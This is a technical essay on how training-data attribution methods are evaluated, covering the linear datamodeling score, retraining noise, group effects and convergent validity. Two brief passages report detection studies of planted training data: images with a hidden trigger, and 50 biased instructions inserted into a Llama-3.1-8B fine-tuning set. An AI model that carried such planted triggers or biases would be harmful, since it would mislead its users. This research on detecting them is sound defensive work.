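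| Ilyas and Engstrom | MAGIC | Gemma-2B, instruction data | 99 per cent | Same seed in every run | 0.97 |

LDS values from different sources aren't comparable, because subset size and the treatment of seeds both affect them. Averages over datasets also hide large differences between datasets. Keyword matching scored 0.25 and LoGRA 0.27 on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, but they scored 0.03 and 0.20 on FLAN, a mixture of language tasks. Perhaps the share of unsafe answers in a subset matters so much on SafeRLHF that a method only has to recognise such answers to score well.

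AirRep is an awkward case for reading the LDS as a test of measurement. It doesn't use the gradients of the model in question, yet the encoder trained on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as the best gradient methods on Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. Like a BM25 score, an AirRep score stays the same if the training run changes, so on the causal account of validity it predicts influence but doesn't measure it.

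### Near-perfect prediction for one run

The two values for MAGIC depend on a different target. When training is random, the squared error of a prediction $\hat f$, averaged over runs, has two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\mathbb E\big[(f-\mathbb E[f])^2\big].$$

The first part is the error in predicting the average run. The second is the variation between runs on the same data, which no attribution method can reduce. Ilyas and Engstrom make the second part zero by fixing the initial parameters and the data order in the original run and every retraining, so that the runs differ only in their data.

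MAGIC's exact derivative also removes most of the first part. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random sets of 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on instructions and predicted its loss on exam questions. MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

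This is strong evidence that influence on a particular run can be predicted. But the removals were small, and MAGIC's LDS fell as Ilyas and Engstrom dropped more of the data, up to 20 per cent, because a derivative is only accurate for small changes to the full training set. Training also had to be smooth. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

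The comparison with TRAK and EK-FAC is also a little unfair, since people mostly use these methods to predict the average result over seeds. The gap is better read as a combination of worse estimates and a different target. Someone who wants the average can run MAGIC with many seeds and average the predictions, but its accuracy on one seed doesn't show how many seeds that would take.

### Group effects that do not add

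The LDS is defined using sums of scores, so it can't distinguish bad scores from a bad assumption that effects add up. Quirke and colleagues state this assumption in the guide to their library, which says that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of its leave-one-out effects. *RL-IF* applies the LDS to simulated walking robots, removing random sets of 4,096 records of experience. It describes the result as a measure of how well scores work as a linear proxy for collective influence, which is a more modest claim than calling it a measure of accuracy.

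Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested the additivity assumption where it is most likely to fail, on groups of similar training examples. They retrained small models from scratch without each group and compared the change in average test loss with the sum of the group's influence scores. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero on the hardest cases.

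Their correction keeps one more term of the expansion. Let $\Delta_S$ be the influence function's estimate of how far the parameters move when group S is removed, and $H_f$ the matrix of second derivatives of the behaviour measure. The effect on the output is then approximately

$$\nabla f^{\top}\Delta_S+\tfrac12\,\Delta_S^{\top}H_f\,\Delta_S.$$

The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second contains a product for every pair of examples in the group, so it grows quickly when the examples push the parameters in the same direction. The second term improves the prediction even when only one example is removed. When the 10 is removed and the query is 3, the estimated shift is −1.5 and $H_f$ is 1, so the prediction changes from −1.5 to −1.5 + 1.125 = −0.375, much closer to the true value of 0. In the retraining experiments, the second term raised the rank correlation in all six cases,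 by as much as 0.67.

The same problem appears when people use scores to choose data. Heo and colleagues selected 5 per cent of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average test result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from choosing at random. Adding the interaction term raised the average to 66.9. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so each adds less once the others are included.

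A method can also predict a subset's effect without simply adding up individual scores. AirRep gives more weight to the examples in a subset that are most relevant to the query, which raised its average LDS from 0.20 to 0.26. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) recommends testing a method's direct prediction for each subset as well as the sum of its scores, because different rules can produce the same individual scores. For example, two documents each have a Shapley value of ½ whether either one is enough to teach a fact or each teaches half of it. If only one document stays, the whole fact is still taught in the first case, but only half of it in the second.

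A summed prediction near zero is also ambiguous, because it may mean that no example in the group matters much or that large effects cancel. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) split random groups of handwritten digits into two clusters and found that the clusters' effects often had little in common. In one group, the two clusters' effects had opposite signs for several digits. The error of the sum tended to be larger when the scores within a group varied more.

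Epifano and colleagues object that rank correlation ignores the size of effects, and this applies to groups as well. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the plain sums already ranked the groups accurately, but correcting them brought the predicted effects closer in size to the true ones. For one image classifier with 30 per cent of its data removed, weighting the two clusters separately raised R², which is 1 when every prediction is exact, from 0.891 to 0.945. The 0.891 figure already included a correction to the overall scale. Choi and colleagues compared the predictions with the proximal Bregman response function, an easier standard for influence functions to meet than retraining.

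The same thing happens in the example with four numbers. If the behaviour measure is the mean itself, the influence function has an LDS of exactly 1, even though every actual change is twice the predicted change.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

Few people want to delete a random half of their training data. A publisher may ask a company to delete the publisher's articles, and a developer investigating a strange answer reads the documents with the highest attribution scores. Random halves represent these uses poorly, especially when text repeats. If ten documents state a fact, a random half leaves out all ten about once in a thousand draws, so a test with 100 subsets will probably not include a model trained without the fact.

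A more direct test is to remove the k examples that a method ranks highest for a query, retrain, and measure how much the loss rises. Removing the examples chosen by a better method should raise the loss more. The LoRIF study used this test on Wikipedia text, alongside its leave-one-out check.

Another version counts how many predictions flip. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, took 100 test images that a classifier got right, or 50 test items for a text task. For each one, they removed the top-ranked training examples of the same class, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the prediction was wrong. They repeated this with more examples removed each time, stopping once the prediction flipped. Without the same-class restriction, a method could do well just by recognising the class. Stopping at the first flip gives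 each prediction several chances to flip by luck, so the results mean little without a control that removes random examples in the same way.

These tests can rank methods very differently from the LDS. Suppose 100 documents each have an effect of 1 on an output, 50,000 others have effects of 0.1 or −0.1 in equal numbers, and all the effects add. Over random halves of the data, the small effects account for five sixths of the variance in the output because there are so many of them. A method that scores the 100 important documents perfectly and gives all the others zero would therefore have an LDS of about 0.4, while one that gives zero to the 100 and scores the rest perfectly would have an LDS of about 0.9. The first method would still easily win a test that removes each method's 100 top-scoring documents, because the second method's top 100 would include none of the important ones.

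Flipping tests also depend on how close a prediction already was to flipping, and they leave out harmful examples, whose scores count as much as any others in the LDS. Their ranking of methods also varies by dataset. In the experiments by Tailor and colleagues, EK-FAC was the best of the older methods on pictures of clothing and on the text task, but TRAK was the best of them on CIFAR-10, where it nearly matched the paper's own methods.

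Success at flipping didn't carry over to other tasks. On CIFAR-10, Tailor and colleagues also used each method to select 500 images for training a new classifier. Training on the images selected with TRAK gave an accuracy of 15.7 per cent, compared with 30.8 per cent for random images. Much of that gap arose because the selection included too many images of some classes. When they planted images with a hidden trigger in the training set, TRAK ranked fewer than 1 per cent of the relevant ones in its top 50, while a plain comparison of the network's internal representations found 98.5 per cent.

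The LoRIF study provides some evidence on the other side. Li and colleagues compared the LDS with a test that needs no retraining. The test takes one extra gradient step on the top-ranked examples and measures how much more probable the query's text becomes. The two agreed closely across attribution methods, again except for the comparison of internal representations, and Li and colleagues suggest using the gradient-step test for models too large to retrain. Researchers can use this agreement when choosing among gradient methods, but can't rely on it when comparing gradient methods with other methods.

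### From subsets to one document

A high LDS shows that, when many examples are removed at once, the summed scores rank the remaining random subsets of a certain size in roughly the right order, for the kind of model and query tested. If effects add, it also shows that scores and effects agree over the training set as a whole. A method with a high LDS is therefore a sensible choice for predicting which of several large random samples would train a better model.

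A high LDS doesn't guarantee that the score of any particular document is right. In the example with 100 important documents, a method could give one of them a score of zero and get every other score right, and its LDS would fall by less than 0.001. An LDS of 0.96 would be possible even if 47 of the 100 had a score of zero. The errors may well be spread more evenly than that, but we can't tell from the LDS, because it adds them together.

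The developer who blames a forum post for the wrong opening year therefore needs evidence about that post. A method with a high LDS on similar models is a good way to find the post among millions of documents, but showing that it mattered requires retraining without the post and its copies. If that takes too much compute, a reasonable substitute is to remove a few dozen equally high-ranking documents, one at a time, from a smaller fine-tuning run and report how often removal had the predicted effect.

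## Noise in retraining and in the scores

Noise can weaken the correlation between attribution scores and retraining results even when the attribution method is good. The retrained models may vary so much by chance that no score could predict them, or the scores may change from one training run to the next. A researcher has to measure both kinds of noise before concluding that the method is at fault.

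### Fifty models with each image and fifty without

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured the noise in leave-one-out effects for every pair of training and test images in two small datasets. One had 150 training images of three handwritten digits and 900 test images, and the other had 500 training and 500 test photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained a small network from ten seeds and saved it after each of the last five passes through the data, which gave 50 models. They then repeated this with each training image's weight set to zero in turn.

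For each of the 135,000 pairs of digits and 250,000 pairs of photographs, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero. They ran the same test on the scores from several attribution methods. The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true average were zero. The table gives mean p-values.

| Data | What varied between runs | Leave-one-out effect | Influence function | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
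|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Digits | Order of the data | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Photographs | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |

When the initial weights varied, the test couldn't distinguish most effects from noise, especially on the photographs. The order of the data mattered less on the digits. In a check on all 60,000 training digits, with 1,000 pairs, the leave-one-out effect had a mean p-value of 0.761.

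Grad-Cos scores were far more stable than the effect they were supposed to estimate, and Nguyen and colleagues call the method overconfident. They also found that the average scores from the different methods correlated strongly with one another but not with the average leave-one-out effects. Restricting the comparison to pairs with a p-value below 0.05 raised the correlation with retraining, but it stayed weak. The methods were better at predicting which pairs were noisy, since the standard deviation of each method's scores across models, except for Grad-Cos, tracked the standard deviation of the leave-one-out effect. Measuring how much scores vary between seeds may therefore be a low-compute way to predict whether retraining will be noisy.

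They advise trusting attribution only for pairs with little noise, and evaluating methods on those pairs. Selecting the pairs requires care because, even if no image had any effect, a correct test would give a p-value below 0.05 for 5 per cent of them, or 12,500 pairs. Pairs selected for a large measured effect also tend to have true effects smaller than the measured ones. A researcher could avoid this bias by choosing the pairs with half of the seeds and measuring their effects with the other half.

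### Problems with the test

Nguyen and colleagues paired each run without an image with a run on the full data that started from the same initial weights, but their test doesn't use the pairing. It compares each of the 50 models trained without the image to each of the 50 trained on the full data, and computes the variance of all 2,500 differences. If paired runs tend to end with similar losses, the test overstates the noise, because most of that variance comes from differences between seeds that would cancel in a paired comparison.

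It also treats the 2,500 differences as independent, although they come from only 100 models. For unmatched models, this makes the standard error too small by a factor of √50, or about 7. If a pair's reported p-value is 0.025, the correct value would be about 0.75. The true factor is larger, because five checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

These errors shift the p-value in opposite directions. Let σ² be the variance of the loss between models, r the correlation between matched models, and T the number of models. The squared standard error is 2σ²(1 − r)/T for a matched comparison and 2σ²/T² in the published test. With T = 50, the two are equal only if r is 0.98. The test finds too many effects if r is lower than this and too few if r is higher.

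The results on CIFAR-10 photographs suggest that the test sometimes finds too few real effects. If no image had any effect, a correct test would give p-values that average 0.5, and real effects would lower the average. Yet all nine CIFAR-10 experiments in the paper's full list have a mean p-value above 0.5 for the leave-one-out effect. (The mean for one of them, with varying data order, is 0.623 in the list but 0.487 elsewhere in the paper.) Nearly identical matched runs would explain this pattern, and a matched test would then have found much less noise. On the digits, by contrast, the test could have found that almost every image reliably affects every test image because it treated too many differences as independent.

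In comparing model sizes, Nguyen and colleagues report that adding a layer to the digit network raised the mean p-value from 0.025 to 0.370. But their full list shows that the 0.025 came from varying the data order and the 0.370 from varying the initial weights. When the initial weights varied for both networks, the mean rose only from 0.331 to 0.370. Their comparison with a larger pretrained network is better, since its value of 0.786 and the smaller digit network's 0.025 both came from varying the data order.

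The study shows that a leave-one-out effect from one pair of runs may be mostly chance. But its p-values don't show how large the noise is relative to the effects, which a researcher would need to correct a correlation for noise.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Charles Spearman derived the correction in 1904 for psychological measurements. Vary and colleagues apply it to the LDS, the correlation between summed attribution scores and the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data.

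Let F be the average output for a given subset over all possible seeds, and G the method's prediction. A researcher who trains R models on the subset sees F plus the average of R random errors. If each error has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and the errors are independent of G, they leave the covariance between G and the output unchanged but add $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ to the variance of the output. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

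$$r_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(G,F)}{\sigma_G\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}}=\frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}.$$

The noise-to-signal ratio λ is the variance from training randomness divided by the variance from the choice of subset. Training randomness lowers the correlation, and retraining on more subsets only makes the estimate of that lowered correlation more precise.

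Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three models. The table shows how a true correlation of 0.50 would appear with different numbers of seeds per subset.

| Model and data | λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| BERT, QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 small, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

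The photograph classifier starts from random weights, while the two language models start from pretrained ones, which probably explains much of the difference in λ. Each ratio is a median over queries, so some queries are noisier.

Noise can therefore reverse a comparison between datasets. With five seeds, an LDS of 0.39 on the photographs corresponds to a true value of 0.50, while 0.46 on WikiText-2 corresponds to 0.48. Within one dataset, noise lowers every method's correlation on a given query by the same factor, which shrinks the gaps between methods but doesn't change which one is best.

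The ratios also quantify the advantage of random halves over single removals. If effects add, choosing a random half of n examples produces about n/4 times the variance between the effects of single examples, or 12,500 times for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. With λ at 3.43, the training noise in one run has about 43,000 times the variance of the single effects. Without matched seeds, a researcher would need roughly 43,000 retrainings per image before differences between images accounted for half of the variance in the averages. Matching would reduce this number, but with only a few retrainings per image, the highest correlation any score could reach would still be close to zero.

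### Correcting the correlation with fewer retrainings

Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise. The variance between the two outputs for each subset, averaged over the subsets, estimates the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ of a single run. The noise variance of a two-seed average is half of that. Suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 2.7 across subsets and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 3.4. Subtracting half of 3.4 from 2.7 leaves a variance of 1.0 due to the subsets themselves. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.30 for the noise then gives 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0), or about 0.49.

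The usual alternative is to average over more seeds, which leaves fewer subsets when the number of retrainings is fixed. Vary and colleagues prove error bounds for both approaches. Halving the bound takes eight times as many retrainings with plain averaging, even with the best choice of R, and four times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging over 20.

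Some researchers may want to reproduce a conventional five-seed LDS, including its noise, to compare it with published values. Estimating it from two seeds took one-half to one-fifth as many retrainings for the same accuracy.

Using few subsets introduces another bias, which lowers the LDS on average. When the true rank correlation is 0.48 and the data are roughly normal, four subsets give 0.39 on average, and 100 give 0.476. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove this bias, but a formula from 1948 does. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the formula were as accurate as 96 without it, judged against the LDS on the fixed collection of 300 subsets from which the smaller samples came.

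The corrections rest on several assumptions:

- The seeds must be independent between retrainings and independent of the seeds behind the scores. If scores and retrainings shared a seed, their errors could be related, and the correlation could be too high instead of too low.
- The noise correction applies to ordinary correlation. Converting the result to a rank correlation assumes that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. In 220 tested settings this was accurate to within 0.006 on average, although the data for both language models departed from normality.
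- The subsets must be independent. For WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues used the same seeds for every subset. They subtracted each seed's average output, which removes any effect that the seed has on all subsets alike, but some dependence may remain.

The estimate is also unstable if the subsets barely affect the output, because its denominator is then close to zero. Correcting for random noise does not fix a criterion that measures the wrong thing, such as the effect of further training instead of retraining.

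### How many runs one effect needs

A developer who wants the effect of a single document can estimate the necessary number of runs before starting. Suppose that removing the document raises the loss by 0.01 on average, and that the difference between matched runs has a standard deviation of 0.05. With n pairs, a 95 per cent interval extends $1.96\times0.05/\sqrt n$ on each side of the measured average. For an interval centred on 0.01 to exclude zero,

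$$n>\left(\frac{1.96\times0.05}{0.01}\right)^2=96.04,$$

so the developer needs 97 pairs, or 194 training runs.

Even then, the measured average will be below 0.01 about half the time, and in those cases the interval will include zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the developer needs about 197 pairs. The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect of 0.001 would take 9,604 pairs just for an interval centred on that effect to have its lower end at zero.

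Matching the seeds greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If the losses of matched runs have a correlation of 0.9, unmatched runs would need ten times as many pairs, about 960, for the same precision. The same full-data runs can also be reused for every document, so measuring 100 documents with 97 seeds takes 97 × 101 = 9,797 runs instead of 19,400. If none of 1,000 tested documents has any effect, about 50 of the 95% intervals will still exclude zero by chance, so a developer who searches for influential documents this way should repeat the measurement with new seeds.

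### Noise in the scores

Attribution scores also vary with the training seed, because each seed produces a different model. TRAK adds randomness through its projection matrices, and EK-FAC through the labels it samples to estimate curvature. Nguyen and colleagues mislabelled 10 per cent of their training images and used each model's scores to look for them. The share they found varied widely between models.

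The usual remedy is to compute the scores on E models and average them. If c is the noise-to-signal ratio of a single set of scores, averaging works much as it does for retraining, and the two kinds of noise combine:

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx\frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{(1+\lambda/R)(1+c/E)}}.$$

With λ = 3.43, c = 1, five retraining seeds and one set of scores, a true correlation of 0.50 is measured as 0.27. Vary and colleagues use this relationship to predict a large ensemble's performance from that of a small one. Two sets of scores were usually enough to predict the LDS of the larger ensembles to within 0.008. The version of TRAK that uses one model per set needed five sets on CIFAR-10 because its scores were so noisy.

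It makes sense to correct for noise in retraining, because that noise comes from the test and won't affect someone who uses the scores. Noise in the scores does affect a user who computes them on one model. Correcting for it estimates the accuracy of an infinite ensemble, which would be too optimistic for that user.

The order of averaging also matters. *TRAK*'s score is the product of two parts, one from the gradients and one from the model's errors on the training examples. For numerical stability, the standard version averages each part over the models before multiplying, according to *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025). If the gradient part is 4 in one model and 0 in another, and the error part is 0.1 and 0.9, the average of the two scores is 0.2, but the product of the averages is 1. *Small-to-Large Generalization* leaves out the error part, because it often rounds to zero when models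 are confident, and finds that the predictions get no worse.

Scores for groups of examples can be more stable than scores for single ones. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) attributes the behaviour of models for tabular data to the synthetic tasks they trained on. Across seeds and checkpoints, the stability of the scores for single tasks was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn, 0.78 for TRAK and 0.70 for a comparison of internal representations. Summing the scores of tasks generated by the same mechanism raised these values to 0.91, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.72. When several tasks are interchangeable, a small change in the estimates can reorder them without changing their total. However, the totals can't identify a particular task. Two methods can also each give stable scores that differ on which tasks matter.

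### Splitting the variance by source

A researcher can use generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed in the 1960s, to decide whether to train more models or draw more projections. This requires adding the other sources of noise to the earlier formula for documents and seeds. A single noise-to-signal ratio isn't enough for this decision.

Noise affects a ranking of documents through its interaction with the documents. A seed that raises every score by 2 leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that raises some scores more than others can change it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies this distinction to rankings of AI agents and stresses that reliability depends on the particular design and the conditions over which someone wants to generalise, not on the benchmark alone. The same is true of attribution methods. Variance between random subsets is signal in the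 LDS, but it is noise if TRAK trains its models on random subsets to produce one set of scores.

A study of attribution scores could use one query and 200 documents. The researcher draws five random subsets of the remaining training data, adds the 200 documents to each, and trains on each subset with the same four seeds. That takes 20 runs. With three checkpoints from each run and three random projections for each checkpoint, there are 180 lists of 200 scores. The reliability of an average over such lists is

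$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{ds}^2}{n_s}+\dfrac{\sigma_{du}^2}{n_u}+\dfrac{\sigma_{dc}^2}{n_c}+\dfrac{\sigma_{dp}^2}{n_p}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n}},$$

where d stands for documents, s for seeds, u for subsets, c for checkpoints and p for projections. The numbers $n_s$, $n_u$, $n_c$ and $n_p$ count how many of each the average covers, n is the number of lists, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance, which is assumed to be independent between lists.

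Suppose the study finds a document variance of 1, and interactions of 2 with seeds, 0.5 with subsets, 0.2 with checkpoints and 1 with projections, with a remainder of 1. The formula then predicts the reliability of designs that nobody has run yet:

| Design, with one checkpoint | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One run, one projection | 0.18 |
| One run, 20 projections | 0.26 |
| Ten seeds, same subset and projection | 0.33 |
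| Ten seeds, a new projection for each | 0.48 |
| Ten seeds, a new subset and projection for each | 0.61 |

Extra projections barely help here because the seeds cause most of the noise. The last three designs all take ten training runs, but changing the subset and the projection with every seed nearly doubles the reliability.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) gives a worked example of this estimation. It trains two kinds of game-playing agent with the same 30 seeds and separates the variance due to seeds, maps, their interaction, and chance in replaying a map. It estimates the replay variance from repeated plays by the same agent on the same map, then subtracts it from the variation between seeds and maps to get their interaction. In attribution, recomputing a score with the same model and projection usually gives the same number, so such repeats would add little.

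Small studies can give estimates so imprecise that they are almost useless. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used only five models to estimate how reliably a set of tests ranks language models, and got a coefficient of 0.251 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.000 to 0.879. An attribution study can easily include hundreds of documents but have only four seeds. A seed that raises the result for one tutorial may raise it for every tutorial written in the same style, so 200 documents aren't 200 independent pieces of evidence about the seed's effect. The study's intervals should therefore come from resampling whole training runs as well as documents.

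### Influence as a hypothesis test

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) builds training noise into the definition of influence. A document is influential if a model's loss on a query makes it easy to tell whether the document was in the training data.

Panda and colleagues give an example with two documents. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. The average effects are equal, but a developer who retrains once would prefer to remove the first, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would prefer to remove the second. They capture this difference with a curve that shows the lowest possible rate of misses for each rate of false alarms.

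Whole curves are hard to compare because one document's curve can be higher than another's in some places and lower in others. Under certain conditions, though, the curve for a process of many small steps provably approaches the curve for two normal distributions with equal spread. That curve depends only on μ, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. In the sample-size example, with a correlation of 0.9 between matched runs, the loss has a standard deviation of about 0.11 between seeds, so an effect of 0.01 gives a μ of 0.09. Someone who saw one model's loss could correctly guess only 52 per cent of the time whether its training data included the document.

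This μ is a ratio of effect to noise, so it rises when a developer makes training more repeatable, even if the average effect on the loss stays the same. It can be used to judge whether an effect would stand out in one retraining, but not to predict how much the loss would change.

Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings per document. The f-INE algorithm instead compares gradients during training. After each pass through the data, it measures how well the query's gradient aligns with the gradients of a random batch that includes the document and another that doesn't. It then searches for the threshold that best separates the two sets of measurements. The paper describes this as a single training run, although the algorithm also trains an auxiliary model to remove trends that both models share.

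The algorithm departs considerably from the definition. Both sets of measurements come from a model that trained on the document, and the algorithm uses variation between stages of training in place of variation between seeds. The theorem that connects a single step to the whole run gives only an upper bound on the total influence. The algorithm also keeps the largest estimate of μ over all thresholds, which tends to exaggerate small differences.

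Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned on instructions that included 50 biased ones about Joe Biden. The top 20 per cent of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 per cent of the biased instructions, compared with 44 per cent for LESS, which averages gradient similarities across checkpoints. One subtly biased instruction had an unremarkable average similarity but unusually high similarities at a few checkpoints, and only f-INE ranked it in the top tenth.

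f-INE's scores also reportedly varied less across three seeds than those from LESS. The standard deviation of an example's score, divided by the absolute value of its mean, was on average 64 per cent lower for f-INE. This ratio is a poor basis for comparing the two methods because it becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. The subtly biased instruction, for example, scored 0.04 with LESS and 2.64 with f-INE. Adding 10 to every LESS score would greatly lower the ratio for LESS without making its ranking more repeatable. It would be fairer to compare how well each method's rankings correlate across seeds.

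### When averaging discards influence

Whether variation between seeds is noise depends on the claim. Suppose that removing the forum post about the bridge would lower the probability of the wrong year by 0.5 in the developer's own training run but would not change it in nine runs with other seeds. The average drop over the ten runs is 0.05, a tenth of the post's effect on the model that gave the wrong answer. To explain that model's answer, the developer should keep the seed fixed, as MAGIC does, instead of averaging over new ones.

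Random projections and sampled labels play no part in training the model, so averaging over them removes noise from the scores whatever the claim is. It doesn't remove errors that are the same every time, such as those from a poor approximation of the Hessian.

Scores from several checkpoints in the last few passes over the training data may differ mostly by chance, in which case averaging them is harmless. But if the model learned something from a document early in training, the document's scores at early and late checkpoints differ for a real reason, and averaging them hides when the learning happened. Averaging over models trained on random halves of the data also changes what the score measures. Some of those models will have been trained on only one of two identical documents, which makes that copy look more important than it is when both are present.

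*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages over models near one trained model. The method nudges the trained model's parameters at random many times, while the training loss and an extra penalty pull them back. An example's score depends on the covariance between its loss and the query's loss across the nudged models. This covariance estimates the effect of removing the example, so it has the sign used here. More nudges reduce the sampling noise, but the penalty's strength and the nudges' size are part of the score's definition, so changing them can change what the score estimates.

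To compare their method with others, Kreer and colleagues ran the whole experiment five times on CIFAR-10, including the retraining and scoring. Their method and EK-FAC had similar LDS values, and on the larger sets of training images the gap was within the margin of error. Repeating everything is a good way to show how much a result depends on chance, and averaging the five results is appropriate because the claim is about the methods in general.

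An average may not be enough, even for future models, because Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that removing an example can change the spread of outputs while barely changing their mean. A developer who has trained ten models with a document and ten without it should therefore plot all twenty outputs before comparing the averages.

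## Convergent and discriminant evidence

Averaging can make attribution scores repeatable, but repeatable scores may still measure something other than influence. One way to check is to compare them with other measures. The scores should correlate strongly with scores from other methods that estimate the same effect, and much less with quantities they aren't meant to measure. Psychologists call the first convergent evidence and the second discriminant evidence.

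### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that psychologists need both kinds of evidence together. Every test combines a trait, such as honesty, with a method, such as ratings by classmates, and both affect the scores. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the honesty ratings correlated only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The 0.74 therefore probably reflects how children rate one another more than either trait.

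A test can also fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. Three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness. That left little reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. They give four rules for reading it:

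1. Measures of one trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever method measures them.

In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) include a further guideline that the average correlation between traits should be similar for every method. A much higher average for one method suggests that the method itself is producing the correlations. They also point out that the original guidelines ignore measurement error and lack significance tests.

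### An invented matrix for attribution

In attribution, training documents take the place of test-takers. A trait is influence on one behaviour, such as the loss on one query, and a method is an attribution algorithm or retraining. The table can also include rival quantities as extra traits, preferably with two measures of each. For example, keyword matching and an embedding model (a network that turns texts into vectors for comparison) both measure text similarity, and a document's loss and the length of its gradient both give some indication of its difficulty.

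The table below uses invented numbers for two unrelated queries, one about the year a bridge opened and one about a cake recipe. The correlations are between the absolute values of the scores, because a large gradient can push a document towards either end of a ranking. The values in parentheses are reliabilities, meaning correlations between repeated measurements.

| | Grad-Dot, bridge | Grad-Dot, cake | Influence function, bridge | Influence function, cake | Retraining, bridge | Retraining, cake |
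|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot, bridge | (0.95) | | | | | |
| Grad-Dot, cake | 0.90 | (0.95) | | | | |
| Influence function, bridge | 0.82 | 0.77 | (0.92) | | | |
| Influence function, cake | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 | (0.92) | | |
| Retraining, bridge | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.09 | (0.50) | |
| Retraining, cake | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.01 | (0.50) |
| Gradient length | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

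Grad-Dot's and the influence function's scores for the bridge query correlate at 0.82, but this alone doesn't show that the methods confirm each other. Grad-Dot's scores for the bridge also correlate at 0.77 with the influence function's scores for the cake, so most of the agreement has nothing to do with the bridge. Within each method, the scores for the two queries correlate even more strongly, at 0.90 and 0.85, which breaks the third rule. Retraining shows almost no overlap between the documents that matter for the two queries.

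The bottom row suggests the reason. Both gradient methods mostly rank documents by gradient length. A partial correlation shows how much agreement remains once gradient length can no longer contribute. It is the correlation between what is left of A and B after subtracting the best straight-line prediction of each from C:

$$r_{AB\cdot C}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}.$$

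With gradient length as C, the 0.82 falls to 0.24.

The scores still contain some information about the right query, since they correlate 0.21 and 0.24 with retraining results for the same query and only 0.09 with those for the other query. Noise in retraining lowers these correlations. Correcting the 0.24 for the reliability of both the scores and the retraining results raises it to 0.35. The fourth rule compares the pattern of correlations between queries across methods, so it needs at least three queries. Two queries give only one correlation per method.

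### How far published methods agree

In an early study, *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they computed rank correlations between attribution methods over 500 training examples, averaged over 100 queries. The influence function ranked examples much as Grad-Dot did, but the gradient methods correlated only modestly with methods that compare the model's internal representations of two texts.

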